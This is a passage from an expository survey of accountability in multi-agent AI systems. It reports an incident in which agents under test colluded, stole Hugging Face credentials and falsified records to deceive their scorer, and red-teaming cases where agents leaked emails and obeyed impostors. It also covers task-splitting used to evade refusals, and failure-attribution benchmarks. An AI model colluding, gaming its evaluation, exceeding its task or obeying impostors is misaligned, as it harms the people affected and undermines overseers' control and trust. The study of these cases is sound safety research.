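| A direct assignment, or a place in the division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

These figures, which the investigators had no time to check in detail, suggest that orders explain only a minority of the decisions to join. Most agents appear to have joined because they expected something useful from the attack, although many had no clear idea how it would help.

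Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only one clear case was found of an agent refusing to take part for ethical reasons.

That remark about peers fits the laboratory evidence that cheating spreads by exposure. Still, the 90% figure doesn't measure how much the board changed agents' behaviour. As the Cooperative AI Foundation points out, agents tended to find the board while they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. Most also ran on the same model. Measuring the board's effect would require a comparison with similar agents that had the same internet access but never found the board, and the investigators' records include only agents that used it.

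Whatever the initial cause, the agents did much more than copy one another. They divided up the work, exchanged favours and made commitments in pursuit of a goal that OpenAI would have rejected. That makes this the largest well-documented case of collusion among AI agents, and it happened without a manager who could reward or punish them.

### Why responsibility was hard to reconstruct

Responsibility for the stolen credentials was spread across the group. The board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had a login. A second agent probably passed the search on to a third, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain of this even after reading the transcripts. The third agent found the credentials and posted them for everyone, and many others then used them.

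OpenAI first gave the investigators about 280 selected transcripts. These later turned out to hold only about 30% of the relevant activity, so a report written after the first visit would have missed most of it. On the third visit the investigators received more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300, which they estimated held slightly more than 90% of the activity. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable sender of six more.

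The records were not fully reliable either. Sandbox resets erased some of what the agents had done. Agents had also worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions to deceive the scorer. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries. Every false entry the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

The investigators also had far too much to read, since a single transcript could run to millions of tokens. They gave most of the work to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the analyst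 did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand but say they had to defer substantially to the analysts. Their estimates of motives and participation are therefore less reliable than the count of messages, which came mostly from simple text searches.

OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records reviewed dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the message boards during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis but no other payment. They also acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions because they worried about discouraging other companies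 from inviting outsiders in.

OpenAI's own account is the main source for what people did. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked the activity to ExploitGym agents and their improvised board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage in early July, the leaders of the response did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July.

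This resembles the night before the Challenger launch, when a warning that some staff knew about didn't reach the people who decided to launch. But the Challenger inquiry could question those people in public and print their answers. OpenAI doesn't say who knew what, and it was still reviewing its own processes when it published.

Hugging Face didn't know whom to hold responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

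### Planners, workers and an AI chief executive

Companies that design agent teams have published shorter accounts, mostly of what they changed and why. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it tried to get large numbers of agents to work on one program for days at a time.

Cursor began with agents of equal status. Each looked at a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks for too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then switched to a way of sharing the file without locks, but agents still picked small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

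Cursor then split the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and finished it without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Cursor reported that this solved most of its coordination problems, and that a team built this way wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor had also tried an integrator agent to control quality and settle conflicts between changes, but removed it because it held up the work.

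In both the Cursor and OpenAI cases, it seems to have helped to have an agent responsible for dividing up the work. The OpenAI agents had no formal ranks and took on very ambitious projects, but they soon had coordinators that named an owner for each hard problem. Cursor's first design, in which equal agents worked without such coordinators, failed.

Cursor's account is weaker evidence than an experiment because the company tried its designs one after another and says that the choice of model and wording of prompts also mattered a great deal. A million lines of code measures output and is little guide to how many faults the code contained. Removing the integrator made the team faster, but the gain in speed doesn't show whether more errors got through.

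Anthropic had less success when it put one agent in charge of another. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff could talk Claudius into discounts. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, a second agent called Seymour Cash became chief executive, set sales targets and decided on Claudius's requests to be generous to customers.

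Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so much of the generosity continued in another form. The business began to make money, but Anthropic thought this may have been despite the chief executive. It attributed more of the improvement to better tools and to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

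This was one shop, and Anthropic upgraded the model and the tools in the same period, so its figures can't isolate the effect of adding a manager. They do illustrate a risk that the formal models predict, which is that a supervisor adds a step to the process but little oversight when it has the same weakness as the agent below it, in this case an eagerness to please customers.

### What 474 writing tasks reveal about a strict reviewer

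Waites built a document-writing system that showed the sources to only one of its two reviewers, which was meant to provide a better check. The log covers 474 tasks from early 2026. The system completed 327 of them, 86 failed, and users or the system abandoned nearly all the rest. A completed task cost $0.29 on average.

The reviewer with access to the sources judged 381 of 733 drafts (52%) to be fabricated. The share of false text could be lower, because a single unsupported claim was enough for the verdict and a task sent back several times could add several rejected drafts to the total. Some rejected claims may also have been true. In one series, the reviewer rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features. Some of those features existed, but the reviewer's documents didn't describe them.

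The nearly even split between accepted and rejected drafts, which Waites takes as a sign of real quality control, isn't strong evidence of it, because a reviewer that tossed a coin would produce much the same split. To find out whether the verdicts were right, people would have to check a sample of both accepted and rejected drafts against the sources.

The reported improvement has a similar problem. In 98 tasks with complete scores, the second reviewer's mark rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 between the first draft and the last. But the system kept revising until that same reviewer gave at least 85, so final marks were high partly because of the stopping rule. An outside judge who didn't know which draft came last would give a fairer measure.

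One task offers a more interesting result. A user asked for a literature review, but the only source was a list of search results with titles, names and short extracts. The system's behaviour changed over five rounds:

| Round | What the writing agent produced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | Rejected as fabricated |
| 2 | A request for clarification | Rejected, with nothing to assess |
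| 3 | An accurate list of the papers | 28 out of 100 |
| 4 | A refusal, with four alternatives | 85 |
| 5 | A fuller version of the refusal | 92 |

The source check stopped the system from inventing material, and the low mark for a bare list discouraged it from doing only part of the job, so an honest refusal was the best option left. A single agent that marked its own work might have stopped at the first draft. However, the system had access to Waites's theoretical writing about how institutions encourage honesty, which may have suggested the refusal. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved towards refusal without that material, but neither case had a comparison case.

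The same division of information can help someone with bad intentions. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes GTG-1002, a hacking group whose spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group used Claude to split the campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then gave them to separate sub-agents. An agent that sees only its own piece has little reason to refuse. In Waites's system, by contrast, the agent that checked for fabrication could see both the draft and its sources.

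### Agents that mistook who was in charge

A reporting line also depends on agents recognising who has the right to instruct them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server (*Agents of Chaos*). Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

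The agents did much of what strangers asked. One researcher complained to an agent, Ash, about a lost email, said time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash sent details of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but then forwarded the whole email that contained it.

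Ash could also mistake a stranger for its owner. When a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's, Ash noticed the impersonation because his account number had stayed the same. He tried again in a new private channel, and Ash accepted him as the owner. Its check depended on the history of a single conversation, and the new channel had no record of the first attempt. Ash then followed his instructions to delete its own memory files and give him administrative control.

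A third researcher gained influence more gradually. He persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. He could edit the document, and he added new rules disguised as holidays and lists of banned members. Ash followed these only about half the time at first, but complied each time after he reworded them. Ash removed people from the server, tried to persuade another agent to shut down, and shared the document with other agents without being asked. In a team with a manager, a change to the manager's standing instructions could pass down the reporting line in the same way.

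An owner could sometimes correct an agent's behavior immediately. A researcher blamed the agent Ash for a breach of privacy until it agreed to leave the server, and for more than an hour Ash kept promising to leave. It stayed when its owner told it to. Ash gave its owner's instructions more weight than a stranger's, but this helped only after the owner had noticed the problem and stepped in.

These cases show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often. Shapira and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses and didn't record every failed attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The agents also ran on software that its makers say is not meant for several users, and with fewer restrictions than the makers recommend. Some attacks failed completely. For instance, Ash refused to forge an email's sender however the researcher presented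 the request.

Agents could refuse correctly and still rely on a poor check. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rejected the email, and one praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy". But they had confirmed the owner's identity by asking the chat account, and an impostor who controlled it would also have answered. The second agent added no protection because both relied on the same source.

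## Tracing a failure to an agent from the record of a run

The outside investigators of the OpenAI incident had to trace agents' messages through about 1,300 transcripts. Most failures of agent teams are much smaller. A few agents answer a question wrongly or deliver a broken program, and leave a log of ten to a few hundred steps. Researchers have collected thousands of these logs and labelled what went wrong. Failure attribution starts from a run that has already failed and works backwards, whereas methods such as REPA predict how far an error would spread through a team.

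### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the kinds of failure that occur. Six experts read about 150 logs from five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Without a list of expected faults, they grouped what they saw into 14 types, which form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). OpenAI's model o1 then applied the taxonomy to 1,642 logs from seven systems.

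| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking when something is unclear (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

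The 14 percentages add up to 100, so each seems to be a share of all the failures found, not of all runs. Agents stepping outside their assigned roles accounted for only 1.5% of failures.

To see whether people could apply the types consistently, three experts labelled 15 logs, five at a time. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa,

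$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two labellers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. That is high, but these experts had just settled the definitions together, and a new group might agree less. The model o1 gave the same label as the experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, because most types of failure are absent from most logs. The model found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of those it reported was a false alarm.

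A failure type can be common without causing many runs to fail. ChatDev's agents repeated finished steps in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. Cemri and colleagues consider withholding information more serious because it appeared only in failed runs. But their percentages fit a sample of 10 successful and 20 failed ChatDev runs, with withholding in only one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents on newer models and found a clearer difference between failed and successful runs for incorrect checks. With Gemini-3-Flash, these appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

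MAST probably misses some rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs under its own scheme. Fifty of those runs were enough to find every broad category, but they contained only 81% of the detailed types. MAST is also based on teams whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise when agents have separate principals and private information, such as when one agent never discovers what another can do.

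### A firmer hierarchy in ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev. Its chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they covered all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checking agents to look for faults specific to the task. In another version, ChatDev repeated its cycle of work and review until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

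| Version of ChatDev | 32 varied programs | HumanEval (short programming problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewritten prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Repeated until the chief technology officer approves | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The scores correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes on the 32 programs. Even if the repeated cycle fixed five programs and broke none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16.

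The experiment also can't show that the hierarchy helped. The paper credits the nine-point gain to giving the chief executive the final say, but that version also gave the checkers better instructions. The repeated cycle let one agent decide when to stop, but it also gave the team more chances to correct its work. A fair test would allow the same number of rounds and change only who can end them.

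A second case study gives some reason to doubt that adding roles reliably improves results. Two agents solved school mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that asked for verification raised their score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Replacing the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and letting only the verifier end the run, gave 85.5%, which was not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, the two changes helped about equally.

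### Asking a model which agent failed

MAST classifies failures by type, but a developer repairing a team also needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first widely used test of whether a language model can work this out. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of the systems automatically, each for a single question. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of an orchestrator and four specialists, and it supplied 58 of the logs.

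Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. The researchers then had GPT-4o try to identify the agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

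The two best-known results come from different methods. Reading the whole log named the right agent 53.5% of the time, and reading step by step found the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would find the right step about 11.6% of the time, so 14.2% is a very small improvement. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer. On Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

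### Where the newest methods stand

By late 2026, the best methods found the right step in nearly half of the same 184 logs. Most of them reorganise the log before a model decides which step caused the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and follows handoffs and repeated details, such as a number or identifier, back to the steps that produced the answer. It gives the model those steps in detail and the rest in outline. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the final error backwards, marking where agents introduced, passed on or corrected a mistake and where they got stuck in loops. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter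 that removes irrelevant details before another method analyses the log.

A better model alone is not enough to trace failures in long logs. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log and a plain request, it found the step that caused the failure in only 2 of the 58 Magentic-One logs. When they gave it their reorganised version of each log, it found the step in 19.

Later benchmarks are harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which has 220 failures from three systems, each with a copy of the system that researchers can rerun. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, and half of the errors came 48 or more steps before the end.

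| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The best simple methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Liao and colleagues | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | DuoTrace, added to an earlier method | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

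The Who&When rows are not directly comparable, because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues withheld it. With 184 logs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the order of the three newest methods is weak evidence of which is best. Scores can also depend heavily on the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *DCFA* that their method found the right step in up to 53.2% of the logs from automatically assembled teams. When Luo and colleagues ran it on two other models, it found the right step in 40.5% and 43.7%.

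Newer methods have not done much better on TraceElephant. *ReCast* (2026) ranked the correct step first in 35.7% of cases from one of the benchmark's systems and 27.0% from another. It scored 84.1% on a different benchmark, AFTraj-2K, so a high score on one set of logs is weak evidence of a high score on another.

People disagree about long logs as well. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. The best method's 24.1% for steps should be judged against that level of agreement rather than 100%. For roles, it scored 51.1%, only 10.8 points more than the 40.3% it would get by always naming the role most often at fault in each set of tasks. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models acting as judges also disagree, even when they have the same information and definitions.

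*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can name the right agent for the wrong action, because an agent may act many times in a run. In Luo and colleagues' results, the step was wrong in about a third of the cases where the agent was right. A developer who knows only that the coding agent was at fault might correct a harmless part of its work. Luo and colleagues note that they have not tested whether correcting the steps their method finds makes the team succeed.

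### One bug and three possible culprits

Suppose the shop's coder writes a bug, the reviewer approves the code, the tester passes it and the release agent publishes it. A benchmark needs one correct answer about which agent is at fault, and that answer depends on how the benchmark defines fault.

Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. Who&When looks for the earliest correction that would have saved the run:

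$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\,\}$$

Correcting any one of the coder, the reviewer or the tester would have kept the bug off the live site. The coder is responsible because it acted first.

TraceElephant instead uses the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

The reviewer could still have caught the bug after the coder's mistake, and the tester could still have caught it after the reviewer approved the code. If the release agent publishes whatever passes the test, failure became inevitable when the tester passed the code, so the tester is responsible. Chen and colleagues hold an agent responsible in this way only if its job includes catching the error. If the tester's job were only to check how the web page looks, the reviewer would be responsible instead.

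Both answers can be useful, because improving the coder would prevent this bug and improving the tester might catch bugs from any source. Under a further LongRCA rule for handoffs, the manager's brief is the step to blame if it already contained the error and the coder merely followed it.

Language models complicate these definitions because they can respond differently to the same input. Suppose correcting the coder's mistake would raise the chance of success from 20% to 60%. Neither definition gives a threshold for saying that the correction "would have saved" the run. Failure is also hardly ever strictly inevitable, since the tester's next attempt might go differently. The annotators relied on judgement. Chen and colleagues provide a partial check by correcting a suspect step and rerunning the team from there. They watch only the next three steps, because flaws in the system's design often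 make it fail later anyway.

If two coders each introduce a bug that would break the feature, correcting either one alone doesn't save the run. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their examples, a team had to find a missing character in a short program. A browsing agent returned incomplete information, the orchestrator passed it on, and an assistant made up an answer from it. Correcting either of the earlier steps would have helped, but correcting the assistant's step would have helped most, so they attributed the failure to the assistant.

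### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) that doesn't require a single culprit. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that agent's act decisive. An agent whose act did not contribute to the outcome has a degree of 0.

When the two coders each introduce a fatal bug, correcting one coder's work makes no difference while the other bug remains. The first coder's act would become decisive after one other change, removing the second bug, so $k=1$ and each coder has a degree of 1/2. If there is instead one bug that either of two reviewers could have stopped, each reviewer's approval is decisive without any other change, so $k=0$ and each reviewer has a degree of 1.

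The rule for combining approvals therefore affects how responsible each checker is, even when all of them make the same mistake.

| One faulty piece of code | Each checker who approved it |
|---|---|
| Both checkers must approve, and both do | 1 |
| Either checker may approve, and both do | 1/2 |
| Two of three must approve, and all three do | 1/2 |
| Two of three must approve, and exactly two do | 1 |

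These numbers don't add up to a fixed total. When the shop's bug gets past the reviewer and tester, the coder, reviewer and tester each have a degree of 1, for a sum of 3. The degrees therefore can't be used as shares of a customer's £900 loss, and any rule that sets those shares when a task is delegated needs some other basis.

The measure can also give uncomfortable results. If five coders each introduce a fatal bug, each has a degree of only 1/5, although the work is much worse than if only one had erred. This resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, in which no one bears much responsibility for a serious harm.

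The degree of responsibility also ignores what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern handle this with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But none of them knows who has the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if the tester thought there was a 10% chance that the code had a bug only the tester could stop, its degree of blame for passing the code unread would be 0.1. Calculating this for a language model would require knowing what the model considered possible, and its log may not show that.

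### Do clear roles help with tracing?

Clear roles could narrow an investigator's search. If only the coder can change the program, a wrong line in it came from the coder. The evidence for a broader benefit is weak. Magentic-One has fixed roles, while Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task. On TraceElephant, one method using the full logs identified the right agent in 67.0% of Magentic-One's failures and 67.1% of Captain-Agent's. It identified the right step in 30.8% and 30.6%, respectively.

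This comparison doesn't settle whether fixed roles help, because the two systems differ in more than their roles. In the Who&When logs, a random guess would identify the right agent 12% of the time for Magentic-One and 29% for the automatically assembled teams. If the gap is similar on TraceElephant, fixed roles could still help somewhat despite equal accuracy.

Hierarchy may also make some failures harder to trace. In Magentic-One, failures clustered in the early steps, when the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. Chen and colleagues located the right step in only 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those that began in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a worker gets stuck on it much later.

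Roles make blame easier to assign. Under TraceElephant's definition, adding "check the expiry time" to the tester's prompt can move responsibility from the reviewer to the tester, even if every agent acts as before. That may be a sensible way to decide who should have caught the bug, but it adds no information about how the bug arose. A better test of tracing, which none of these benchmarks includes, would be to plant the same error in two versions of a team, one with clear roles and one with overlapping roles, and compare how often investigators find it.

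### What the logs leave out

Many logs record what agents wrote but not what they read. Suppose the shop's log shows that the coder set the link to expire after 15 hours. Without a record of what the coder read, an investigator can't tell whether the manager asked for hours, left out the unit, or correctly wrote "15 minutes" in a brief that the software later shortened. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When could not be reliably attributed for reasons like this.

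They measured the effect by removing information from their own logs. With the full record, a model that could look up individual steps found the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Recording each agent's exact input therefore seems well worth the storage, particularly for a team whose agents summarise work for one another.

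Even a complete record of inputs and outputs has gaps. A check that nobody performed leaves no entry, so an investigator has to know who was supposed to perform it. *MAESTRO* found that a failed run may also end without an error message. The log can also be false, as in the OpenAI incident, where agents tampered with records of their own actions. When agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only its part of the record.

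The record usually leaves out the people who built the team, too. A log may contain the instruction that caused a failure without showing who wrote it or who decided that the tester should see only the coder's notes. LongRCA requires the answer to be one of the roles recorded in the run, and Who&When requires an agent. But Cemri and colleagues classed 44% of the failures they found as problems of system design. If the shop's head of engineering set up a tester that never sees the original request, both benchmarks would still require an agent's name. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn against using their method to decide accountability automatically and recommend using it to assist human analysis.

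## Proposals for delegation rules, records and layers of supervision

A missing check counts as a failure only if some agent had a duty to perform it, and investigators can trace an order only if a record shows who gave it. Researchers have proposed ways to write down agents' duties, limit the authority they pass on, record whose authority they act under, and have some agents supervise others. Most of these proposals are designs, though record-keeping has had small or simulated tests and layered supervision has been tested on benchmarks. None of the proposals for long chains of delegation includes an experiment on an actual chain of agents.

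### Duties as well as permissions

Computer scientists were formalising agents' duties long before language models existed. In the early 2000s, Hannoun and colleagues designed MOISE, a model for describing organisations of software agents. *MOS-2* (2015) explains that a role in MOISE is a set of constraints that an agent follows while playing it. Agents can change roles or create new obligations during a run, but only by rules that the designer fixed beforehand. Hübner and colleagues then extended the model into MOISE+. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) says that MOISE+ lets a designer specify an organisation's structure and goals separately and then link them.

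*An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (2010) describes the three parts of a MOISE+ specification. The structural part lists the roles and groups, and which roles can communicate. The functional part is a tree with the overall goal at its root and sub-goals for different agents on its branches. The deontic part (from the Greek for duty) connects roles to goals. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies MOISE+ to agents that learn by trial and error, writes each connection as

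$$\langle tc, y, m \rangle$$

Here $m$ is a mission (a set of goals) and $tc$ is a time constraint. $y$ is 0 if the role is permitted to pursue the mission and 1 if it is obliged to.

The online shop's reviewer might be required to compare the code with the original request and allowed to question the coder. A tool list like the one in Claude Code covers only what an agent can do, so a reviewer that approves code without opening it stays within its permissions. Software could detect the omission by comparing the log with a list of duties, but it could confirm only that the reviewer had opened the request, not that it had understood it.

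### Accept liability or stop and ask

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes rules for markets in which agents with different owners hire one another. An agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If the result is too subjective or too expensive to check, the agent should split the task further, until each piece suits an available check such as an automated test. The shop could delegate "make the link expire after 15 minutes" under this rule. "Write a reassuring email" would be harder to delegate, and splitting it might not help.

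Each agent is then liable to whoever hired it. Suppose the shop hires agent B, which hires agent C from another company. The shop has no contract with C and may not be able to inspect its work, so B checks that work and signs a statement about it. The shop checks B's own work and the signed statement. If C causes a loss, the shop claims from B, even though C was at fault, and B can claim from C.

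This becomes less practical as delegation chains grow, because the person at the top can't audit a subcontractor five steps away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", which are points in the chain fixed in advance by contract. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, or halt and ask the human principal for a new grant of authority.

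The first option requires somebody who can pay, in practice the agent's owner or an insurer. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents post a financial bond before starting work. Accepting liability could be expensive. If an agent uses five sub-agents and each has a 1% chance of causing a separate £900 loss, its owner would pay an average of £45 per job.

An owner who can avoid that cost with a quick request for authority has a reason to make the agent stop every time. The shop's head of engineering would then get a stream of requests about sub-agents she has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues warn elsewhere that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. The second option could also create the "moral crumple zone" they warn against, where a person without real control stays in the chain mainly to absorb the blame.

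The rule would work better if it put firebreaks before irreversible actions, such as emailing every customer, rather than after a set number of handoffs. Tomašev and colleagues similarly call for stricter firebreaks on irreversible tasks. The request would also need to state what the sub-agents will be able to do, so that the person can evaluate it.

### Authority that can only shrink

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent pass on only the permissions a sub-task needs. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents run, turns this into a formula. If $p_0$ is the person who starts a chain and $p_k$ is the agent $k$ steps below, that agent may use only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds:

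$$\text{auth}_k = \bigcap_{i=0}^{k} \text{authority}(p_i)$$

Adding an agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add any. If none are left, the work stops. At the shop, the rule might work as follows.

| | Read code | Change code | Delete old versions | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coder's own login | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
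| Coder working for this manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The coder's login would let it delete old versions, so a manager without that permission could get around its own limits by asking the coder to delete them. To prevent this, the tool has to check the permissions of the whole chain, not just the coder's login.

The rule also causes a problem when the shop wants only the release agent to publish code. If the manager can't publish, neither can a release agent that the manager starts. The shop would have to give the manager a power it should never use, or have the head of engineering start the release agent herself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a possible solution called meta-permissions, which are rules about which permissions an agent may grant. The manager could then authorise the release agent to publish without being able to publish anything itself. SARC's formula doesn't distinguish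 between having a permission and being allowed to grant it.

SARC passes restrictions down the chain as well. Otherwise, an agent barred from an action could delegate it to an agent without that restriction, which Besanson calls constraint laundering. If a sub-agent lacks the information to apply a rule, the system applies it at the lowest level that has the information. Under SARC, the shop's ban on storing customers' email addresses would reach the coder even if the manager left it out of the brief. This could prevent the loss of constraints that Shen and colleagues observed, if someone can write each constraint as a software test.

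Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, with 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. Orders above €50,000 needed approval. A system that checked orders only afterwards let through an average of 26.8 forbidden orders per run, while SARC let through none. But simpler rules that ran before each purchase also stopped them all. SARC did much better at limiting total spending, though Besanson acknowledges that this was mainly because only SARC slowed purchases after an overrun. It also referred about 160 cases per run to a person.

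These results depend on the checks working. When Besanson assumed that the check missed 10% of forbidden orders and that enforcement failed 5% of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders per run went through. The simulation had no chain of delegation, so it did not test the rule on shrinking authority.

### Recording whose authority an action used

Suppose one of the shop's agents has two jobs at once. The head of engineering has asked for a report on failed password resets, and the marketing department wants a summary of customer complaints. Within a few minutes, the agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. The log records the time, agent and tool for each action, but not which job the action was for.

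*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) uses a similar series of five actions. The actions appear to belong to one job when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when grouped by trace, an identifier that connects an action to whatever triggered it. Even an investigator who knows there were two jobs could assign the actions to them in $2^5 = 32$ ways.

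Their proof that this can't be solved from the log is short. Let $E$ be the actions, $C$ the links showing which action triggered which, $a$ the recorded details and $R$ the true assignment of actions to jobs. An ordinary log keeps

$$F(E, C, a, R) = (E, C, a)$$

Two different assignments $R$ therefore leave the same log. The proof assumes that none of the recorded details reveals the job, which makes the conclusion almost immediate. A real log may contain clues, such as a file called "failed resets", so an investigator can often make a good guess. Mishra and Sharad give a six-action example, which the general proof doesn't depend on, but it doesn't illustrate their point because grouping its actions by tool produces the same two groups as grouping them by trace.

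Their remedy is a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. It gives each delegation an identifier tied to the person who authorised it, and attaches that identifier to every tool call made under that delegation. When an agent delegates part of a job, the gateway gives the new delegation its own identifier and links it to the original. An investigator can then retrieve everything done under the head of engineering's request, including the work of sub-agents. If the gateway can't tell which delegation a call belongs to, it records "unknown" instead of leaving a gap.

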